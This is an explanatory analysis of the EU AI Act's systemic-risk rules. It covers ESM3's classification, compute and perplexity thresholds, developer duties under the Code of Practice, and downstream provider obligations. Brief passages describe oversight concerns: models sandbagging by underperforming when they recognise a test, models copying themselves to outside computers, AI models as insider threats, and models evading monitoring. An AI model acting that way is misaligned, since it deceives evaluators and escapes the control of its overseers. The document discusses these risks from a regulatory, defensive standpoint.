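Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act should cover ESM3 but does not seem to as written. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and acknowledge that an attacker would still need materials and access to a laboratory. They also cite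 Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological models are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The danger is therefore plausible but unproven. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to investigate such dangers, but ESM3's provider has no such duty if the model is left out of that class.

The main obstacle to counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model is that it works with the sequences, shapes and functions of proteins rather than with language. The Commission chose language for its test because a model can use it "to communicate, store knowledge and reason", and believes no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Its guidelines also give models of the weather or of physical systems as examples of what falls outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 performs many distinct tasks within biology, and the Act doesn't specify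 whether that kind of generality is enough.

Computation is a further obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues say the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, which would put it between the two lines. That figure looks too high. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and they say it learned from 771 billion tokens, so the usual estimate is only about 6.5 × 10^21, below the lower line. Their figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If the figure belongs to that version, the smallest one fails both parts of the Commission's test. Anyone can download the smallest version, but EvolutionaryScale offers the larger ones only through its own service, with safety filters.

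Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input or output that the Commission may consider. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. They are probably right, but a large language model can also read and write such sequences, so the phrase does not show that lawmakers wanted to include specialised protein models.

Qureshi and colleagues discuss four remedies:

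- **Designation:** the Commission interprets "general-purpose" more broadly and then designates ESM3 under Article 51.
- **New guidelines:** the Commission drops the language requirement, or adds a test for models that are versatile within one field.
- **An amendment:** lawmakers allow the Commission to designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose.
- **Other laws:** the EU adds biological models to its export controls on goods with military uses, or covers them in its planned law on biotechnology.

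They prefer designation followed by new guidelines, because the Commission could do both without new legislation. But a broader reading of "general-purpose" might also cover versatile models of materials or the climate, which pose much less danger. The 2023 white paper on frontier AI preferred targeted rules for narrow models with foreseeable harms, which seems the better solution here too. A rule on biological design tools would take longer to pass, but it could cover small models and specify exactly what their developers must check. Neither approach could recall copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

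### Computation as a substitute for capability

The strongest reason for counting operations is that it lets developers report a model before it exists. They allocate computing power in advance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, but they can't test a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. A trigger that works only on finished models would come too late to cover theft of the model or accidents during testing.

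Operations are also easy to count. The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and an inspector can compare its figure with invoices and electricity use. The result of a capability test depends much more on the tester, who may miss an ability by asking the wrong question. Finally, a threshold based on operations spares small firms. A training run of 10^25 operations needs thousands of chips for weeks, so a start-up cannot reach the threshold by accident.

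In its guidelines, the Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate one at present, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note that more efficient training and progress in reinforcement learning challenged the threshold before authorities had properly begun to apply it. If developers halved the computation needed for a given level of capability every year, matching a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations would take 5 × 10^24 three years later, and the new model would not trigger the presumption. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by adding a lot of capability for comparatively few operations.

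Another problem is that the 10^25-operation threshold doesn't count computation at the time of use. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best. One customer may use a thousand times as many operations on a question as another, and get a much better result from the same model.

Hacker and colleagues also criticise the definition behind the computation threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those of the "most advanced" models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better one. But a model that could help criminals attack hospitals in 2025 can still do so in 2027, even if ten others are better by then. The fixed threshold partly makes up for this, because older models above it are still presumed to belong to the class. But a new model that reaches the 2025 level with a tenth of the computation would fall below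 the threshold and would no longer count as one of the most advanced, so only a designation based on its impact could bring it in.

Some large-scale harms have little to do with how advanced a model is. Hacker and colleagues mention manipulation, discrimination and false answers, which can all cause widespread damage when an ordinary model has enough users. The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold is a better trigger for these harms, but it would be a poor one for dangerous capabilities, because a model has no users while its developer is still training it.

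### A number that has not changed

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. It estimated many of the figures because developers often don't publish them. The number must be considerably higher by now, but it may not match the number of models in the legal class, because some models may never reach the EU market and others may be in the class because the Commission designated them. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

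The Commission "shall" change the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold in the legal text as of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25, and the Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51. But the Commission has studied the question. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), gathered outside experts to work on how to classify models, and one of the six resulting reports is about compute thresholds.

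It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Developers keep using more computation, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year, including some far behind the best. This is an argument for raising it, perhaps to the 10^26 operations used in some US state laws. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous capabilities need less computation, which is an argument for lowering it. The Act's definition favours a higher threshold because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models rather than to a fixed level of danger.

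### Measuring capability with perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use a more direct measure, how well a model predicts text, for shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) also published the company's internal figures on this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss over text the model hasn't seen is its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Lower is better. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity is then 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

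Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on training limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of checking the reasoning that models write down.

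Perplexity has an advantage over a count of operations because it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data in December but objected to using loss alone as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general scale of capability, and that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores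 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's data support this objection. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 on perplexity, although it came out nearly three years later and was far more capable. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow progress now, but it would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025.

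Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, especially since a limit would push companies to improve their models in other ways.

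Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

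Even honestly reported figures can mislead, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a word, with a total loss of 1.4. If one company treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, the models' losses per token are 1.4 and 0.7. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any limit. A fairly easy solution is to measure the loss per character on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could prepare such a text for all the companies.

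Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Larsen and colleagues share the concern that unused methods would build up, since a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended or a thief could pass them to a rival. They still consider the proposal better than no limit, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it.

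Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the Act's idea of high-impact capabilities than perplexity is, but most of them are available only once the model exists.

Article 51 determines which developers have extra duties, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing when a developer should stop. A rough measure is easier to defend for assigning duties, because a mistake means some paperwork and testing for a company rather than the loss of its next model. The Commission could keep the count of training operations for early notice and add a capability score to catch powerful models trained with little compute. This would not require a new law, because Article 51 already lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

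## What a frontier developer must do before and after release

Suppose a developer in San Francisco decides on 10 January to train a language model with 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. It wants to begin the large pre-training run on 1 March and release the model in the EU on 1 October. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of deciding, about five weeks before training begins. Its other main duties come from Article 53, which covers every general-purpose model, and Article 55, which covers only those with systemic risk.

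### Duties for every general-purpose model

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires the developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The documentation also covers the model's architecture, computing power and energy consumption, and the AI Office can ask for it.

The developer must write separate documentation for downstream providers and offer it to them without being asked. If the Lyon firm built its next CV-screening tool on this model, the documentation would have to explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for the firm to meet its own duties for high-risk systems.

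Article 53 also requires the developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Rightsholders can opt their works out of automated data collection, and the developer must detect and respect these opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template the Commission published on 24 July 2025, according to Paul Weiss. Both duties affect choices the developer makes long before release, because it cannot easily remove a newspaper's archive from a model already trained on it.

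Developers of open-source models need not write either set of documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because a published model reveals little about its training data. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the Commission's conditions for these exemptions. The licence may not forbid commercial use or exclude companies with more than a certain number of users, and people must not have to pay for essential functions.

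The San Francisco developer would have the same obligations even if it released its model as open source, because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act lists four extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and it must give the model and the computers that hold it an "adequate level" of protection against attack.

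Article 55 does not specify which tests the developer should run or how much security is adequate. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in most of this detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains ten commitments, covers Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the *Safety & Security Chapter* the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

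If the San Francisco developer has signed the Code, its timetable looks like this:

| Date | Duty | Before release? |
|---|---|---|
| By 24 January | Notify the Commission | Yes |
| By 21 February | Approve a safety and security framework | Yes |
| From 1 March | Run quick tests at set points and protect the model from theft | Yes, and afterwards |
| Before 1 October | Complete a full risk assessment and decide whether to go ahead | Yes |
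| By 1 October | Give the AI Office a report on the model and publish the training summary | At release |
| From 1 October | Monitor the model and keep the report up to date | No |
| Within days of a serious incident | Send the AI Office an initial report | Possibly |

### The framework

The framework describes how the developer will assess and reduce systemic risks from its models. It specifies when during training the developer will run extra tests, which levels of risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add at each level. The developer must also estimate when its models will reach a higher level of risk than any it has built so far. Under the Code, the framework must be approved within four weeks of the notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The developer must then send the full text to the AI Office within five business days.

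Commitment 8 concerns the company's organisation. One way to meet it is to have a board committee oversee systemic risks and to put an executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring them. Ball and Ramakrishnan listed appointing a chief risk officer as a possible duty under an entity-based law, so the Code already includes a small part of that approach. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a detailed checklist for dividing up these responsibilities and describes this division as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification.

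### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code names four systemic risks:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large and sophisticated cyberattacks easier, for example by finding flaws in software automatically.
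- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code mentions discrimination as one to consider. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The risk that a model gives women's CVs lower scores might not meet this condition, because much weaker models can have the same flaw. Rejected job applicants therefore depend mainly on the high-risk rules, even when a frontier model causes the problem.

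### Testing the model

During training, the developer runs fairly light tests, which it can automate. It might run them each time it doubles the training compute. If the results are worrying, it must investigate further. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before release.

For the full assessment, the developer describes how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate". The Code lets the developer choose the tests but sets requirements for their quality. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, using extra training, software tools and more computing time. Otherwise a model might refuse to plan a cyberattack during the test but agree after a criminal has retrained it. Testers must also guard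 against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test.

Under the Code, giving testers at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. This matters because a developer racing its competitors may be tempted to give them only a few days at the end.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor improvements that do not materially raise the risk. For this comparison, the developer can use a model that it released before the Code came out and that nobody has assessed under the Code, provided that it knows the model well and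 has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This second exception should rarely help a frontier developer, because its new models are usually more capable than its old ones.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

For each of the four named risks, the developer divides the model's possible capabilities into measurable tiers. For biological weapons, a model in the lowest tier might help a student no more than a textbook would, while one in a higher tier might solve practical problems that would otherwise have stopped the student. At least one tier must exceed the model's current capabilities, so that the developer has planned for a more capable version.

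The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, the model's development, release or use may continue only if the risks are acceptable. If the model reaches a new tier before the safeguards for that tier are ready, the developer must reduce the risk before continuing, for example by making the model refuse certain requests or by improving security, and then repeat the assessment. The measures listed in the Code include holding back, restricting or recalling a model. Pausing a training run is not listed, but the general rule on development clearly covers it.

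### Protecting the model from theft

The developer must protect the model from the start of its life until it either publishes or securely deletes the parameters. It has to keep a register of every device that stores the parameters, encrypt the parameters, and check the backgrounds of staff who can access them. It must also isolate the model to stop it copying itself to outside computers. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees.

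At a minimum, the protection should withstand an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, but the Code requires protection against one only if the developer counts it among the "other expected threat actors". A leading developer could hardly claim not to expect such an attack, but clearer wording would have left less room for argument.

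A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### The Model Report and release

By the day of release, the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and a detailed argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. For every relevant test, it includes at least five random samples of inputs and the model's responses, so that the AI Office can check the developer's interpretation of the scores.

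In the report, the developer also describes how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work. It must also report developments that change the overall risk, such as a new design that makes training much more efficient. The AI Office can therefore learn about a method long before anyone sells a model based on it, which would be difficult under a use-based law.

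The developer does not need the AI Office's approval of the report to release the model. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends a shorter version without delay. This is much less strict than the licence that *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed. The AI Office may therefore find a serious gap in the testing only when the public is already using the model.

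### Updates and incidents

After release, the developer has to monitor how people use the model and what it can do. It must give enough independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

In December, the developer might want to let the model operate a user's computer. Because this would materially change what the model can do, the developer must redo the full assessment and update the report before customers get the new feature. Even without such a change, it must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model after any later training by its original developer, so the developer's duties continue even if it calls an update "version 2".

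For serious incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from the time the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
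| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

A developer must file a report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The initial deadlines are short for a company that sells its model to thousands of others, because it may not know what a customer's product was doing. The developer therefore has to give customers and users a way to report incidents.

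### Why these are duties about development

Signatories of the Code agree to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", explicitly including development before release. *EU AI Act unpacked*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, traces this requirement to Recitals 114 and 115 of the Act. The Commission considers that the lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", in guidelines quoted by PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

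For the San Francisco developer, most of the work therefore falls before 1 October. In substance, these duties are development-based.

However, these duties apply mainly because of release, so they are much less clear if the developer cancels the release in September. A developer that plans to sell in the EU has little choice but to comply from the start, because in October it can no longer test the model as it was in May.

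### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. The European Commission reports more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. They finished about two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Those in charge of the safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, which helps explain why they could set such demanding requirements.

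The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories that August. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", and that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

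Meta and xAI still have to obey the Act. For example, xAI must publish a training summary and respect copyright reservations as other developers do, but it has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### What a signature changes

A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission will focus on whether the signatory follows the Code. Signing does not prove compliance or create a legal presumption of it. Companies will get that presumption only by following a harmonised standard, once one exists. A signatory may receive a lower fine if it breaks the rules, and it can withdraw from the Code at any time.

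A company that does not sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing.

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. This gave them only a limited advantage over companies outside the Code, because the Commission could not fine anyone during that year.

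### Models released before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the safety chapter's drafters named as typical models with systemic risk.

Developers do not have to retrain an older model, or remove the influence of particular data from it, if doing so is technically or economically infeasible and they justify that claim in the documentation. This concession is sensible because a company may no longer have complete records of data it collected in 2022.

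Unlike the exemption for older hiring tools, this transition has a final date for everyone. The two years matter less than they seem to, because developers replace their best models quickly. But the guidelines treat later training as part of the same model's life, so a developer might argue that a heavily updated model from July 2025 also has until 2027. The AI Office should reject that argument, at least where the update adds dangerous new capabilities.

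### How well signatories comply

Outsiders can check compliance only in part. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and Model Reports, but they are only required to publish summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. OpenAI published the account in July 2026, just before enforcement, and it is useful for showing what OpenAI believes it has to do. But a company's description of its own procedures is weak evidence that it follows them under pressure, for example when a competitor is about to release a better model.

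Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. A request does not mean that a company has broken the rules. The answers may never be fully public, but they should give the AI Office a better basis for judging compliance than the companies' own publications.

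### Whether a voluntary code carries too much weight

*EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, describes the Code as "far closer to a baseline for proving compliance" than its voluntary status suggests. It also warns of a two-tier system that favours signatories. Meta, for example, rejected the Code, but the easiest way for it to satisfy the AI Office may be a gap analysis explaining, measure by measure, how it achieves the same results.

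The Code also contains much that lawmakers never voted on, such as board committees and a 20-day testing period, neither of which Article 55 mentions. The Code formally imposes no new obligations, as the Commission maintains, but a company that ignores one of its measures may have to explain how it still complies with the Act.

The original EU AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended it to companies that had not signed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this reason for concern by deleting that power. Under *Article 56* of the amended Act, the Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but it would have to adopt them openly as law, with a vote by the member states' representatives.

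Someone also has to decide what an "adequate level" of security means. Without the Code, the AI Office would decide case by case, and developers would often find out only during an investigation. The Code's influence is therefore acceptable as long as the Commission accepts other methods in practice, and its treatment of Meta will be an early test of whether it does.

### Developers as judges of their own risks

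The more serious criticism is that the developer defines the risk tiers, chooses most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, and it loses money if it decides the result is not.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has little control over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena objects that developers do not have to disclose these decisions as choices, and proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

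The Code already partly does this. Signatories must justify their risk tiers in the framework, explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and record their key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. Outside evaluators provide a further check. But each company can define its tiers differently, so without a common classification the AI Office may struggle to tell whether one developer's "moderate" risk is another's "high".

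Some self-assessment is unavoidable because nobody else knows the model as well during training, and the Lyon firm also assesses its own hiring tool. Letting a developer decide how much risk is acceptable is harder to justify, because most people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic have no say in the decision. Levy and Perl would have an authority decide, as in aviation.

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Office could then propose minimum tiers for the four named risks, leaving developers free to set stricter ones. This would be difficult for loss of control, where experts disagree about what to measure, but easier for cyberattacks, where testers can observe whether a model breaks into a system.

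The AI Office would also need people who can challenge a developer's evidence. When the Code came out, the experts behind the safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and paying technical specialists much more than usual. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could see how a developer tests its models, but under the current Code the developer would still decide how much risk to accept.

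## A product built on someone else's model

The Lyon firm trained the model behind its first CV-screening tool itself. Suppose it now wants a better tool and licenses a large language model that an American developer trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on 100,000 old job applications and the recruiters' decisions about them. It then adds an interface that scores CVs, and sells the tool to employers under its own name.

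Both sets of rules in the EU AI Act now apply to one product. The developer has the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Lyon firm has the duties for high-risk systems because it offers the tool for ranking applicants. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides this supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The firm is both a fine-tuner and an integrator, and the employer is the deployer. The developer knows how it trained the model but may never hear of the CV tool, while the firm has not seen most of the training data.

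### What the developer owes the firm

Article 53 already requires the developer to offer documentation on the model to the firm. But a developer will probably write one set of documents for all its customers, even though a firm that ranks job applicants needs to know much more about bias than the maker of a recipe app.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the official text of a more specific rule. Under paragraph 4, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The agreement could, for example, require the developer to share its tests for gender bias and to warn the firm before changing the model. The AI Office may also recommend standard terms for supply contracts, which would help small firms that otherwise have to accept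 whatever a large developer offers.

The Lyon firm cannot rely on Article 25 yet, because the article belongs to the postponed high-risk rules and applies to CV-screening tools only from 2 December 2027. A firm that wants to launch a compliant tool that day has to negotiate with the model's developer in the months before, when the developer does not have to agree to anything beyond what Article 53 requires.

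Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the duty to make a written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A developer that releases such a model for anyone to download therefore seems to need an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, including firms it has never heard of. A standard licence is a written agreement of a kind, but it rarely commits the developer to providing technical help. Under Article 53, by contrast, open-source developers don't have to write documentation for downstream firms unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 should explain how the two articles apply together.

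### When the information is too thin

Suppose the developer's documentation describes the training data only as "websites, books and licensed archives". The Lyon firm has to examine its data for bias. It can check its own 100,000 applications, but not the trillions of words the developer used.

The firm can still do much of the work without help. It can check whether changing the name on a CV affects the score, measure accuracy, keep logs and write instructions for recruiters. But it cannot easily find out why the model gives lower scores to CVs with career breaks, or whether the developer already knows about the problem.

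The firm remains responsible for the finished tool. It signs the declaration of conformity and may not sell the tool unless it can show that the tool meets the requirements. The firm can ask the developer for more information, switch to another model, or, as a downstream provider, complain to the AI Office under Article 89.

The EU's Digital Omnibus strengthened the firm's position by applying the same fines to breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25 as to breaches of the high-risk duties. This gives the developer a reason to take requests seriously. But a fine comes long after the planned launch, and a small firm may hesitate to report the company it depends on. Both parties must also make a written agreement, so the firm itself could be fined if there is none.

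Developers will often object that the information is a trade secret. Article 25's protection for trade secrets applies to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, which covers the written agreement. The omission may be a drafting error, because the official summary says that confidentiality applies throughout. A developer could reasonably keep its training methods secret, but it would be hard to justify withholding a known bias against women from a firm that ranks job applicants.

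The firm's information can also go out of date. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a hiring tool with a newer version, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment depends partly on whether it anticipated such an update in the original one. The Lyon firm would therefore benefit from planning for model changes in its first assessment and securing advance notice of them in its contract.

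### When fine-tuning makes the firm a model provider

The Lyon firm has changed the model by fine-tuning it. If every such change created a new general-purpose model, thousands of small companies would have to write documentation and copyright policies for models built mostly by others.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this. As Freshfields explains, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The original took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the line is 10^25. (That this equals the Act's threshold for systemic risk is a coincidence of the example.)

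The firm will not come close. Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters and each application is 2,000 tokens long, which makes 200 million tokens in all. Using the usual estimate, one pass through the applications takes

6 × 200 billion × 200 million = 2.4 × 10^20 operations.

Three passes take 7.2 × 10^20 floating-point operations, about one 14,000th of the 10^25 threshold. Ten modern chips could do this in roughly two days, while reaching the threshold would take 10,000 of them about a month.

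Developers often do not publish their training compute. If the firm does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

The rule matters more for small models. If a start-up takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 operations and trains it further on legal texts, the threshold is 4 × 10^22 operations, which 100 chips could reach in under two weeks. If the start-up crosses that threshold, its duties cover only its modification, according to the European Commission. For example, it would document its own training run and leave the rest to the original developer.

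The one-third rule is easy to apply, and it spares companies that pose little risk. But it measures the computation used to change a model, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Someone can download a model, remove its safeguards with a short training run and publish the result without becoming a model provider. The Code of Practice partly covers this by making the original developer's testers consider what an attacker could do with further training, but nobody has to assess the altered model itself.

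A small firm could also become a model provider without fine-tuning. PPC Land reports that the original developer keeps the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If the Lyon firm built its tool on a model with such an exclusion, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider in the EU. The firm would then have to document a training process it knows nothing about, so it should check the licence before writing any code.

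The guidelines do not determine who pays compensation. The European Commission says that they apply only to the AI Act and not to other EU laws, including those on liability.

### When a customer becomes the provider

An employer that buys the Lyon tool is normally a deployer, but Article 25 makes it the provider if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. If the employer rebrands the tool, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

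Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs and then changes how it uses it:

| What the retailer does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Assesses its own staff for promotion, using attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos | Probably |
| Uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| Retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications | Unclear |
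| Changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear |

Whether a customer becomes a provider depends largely on what the original conformity assessment covered. If the vendor assessed the tool for every kind of job, using it to hire managers changes little. A vendor can therefore either test more at the start or leave its customers with more risk of becoming providers. The unclear cases involve ordinary personnel work, and a retailer that lowers a cut-off through the tool's own settings is unlikely to expect to take on a software company's legal duties. The vendor should normally remain responsible for changes it built into the settings.

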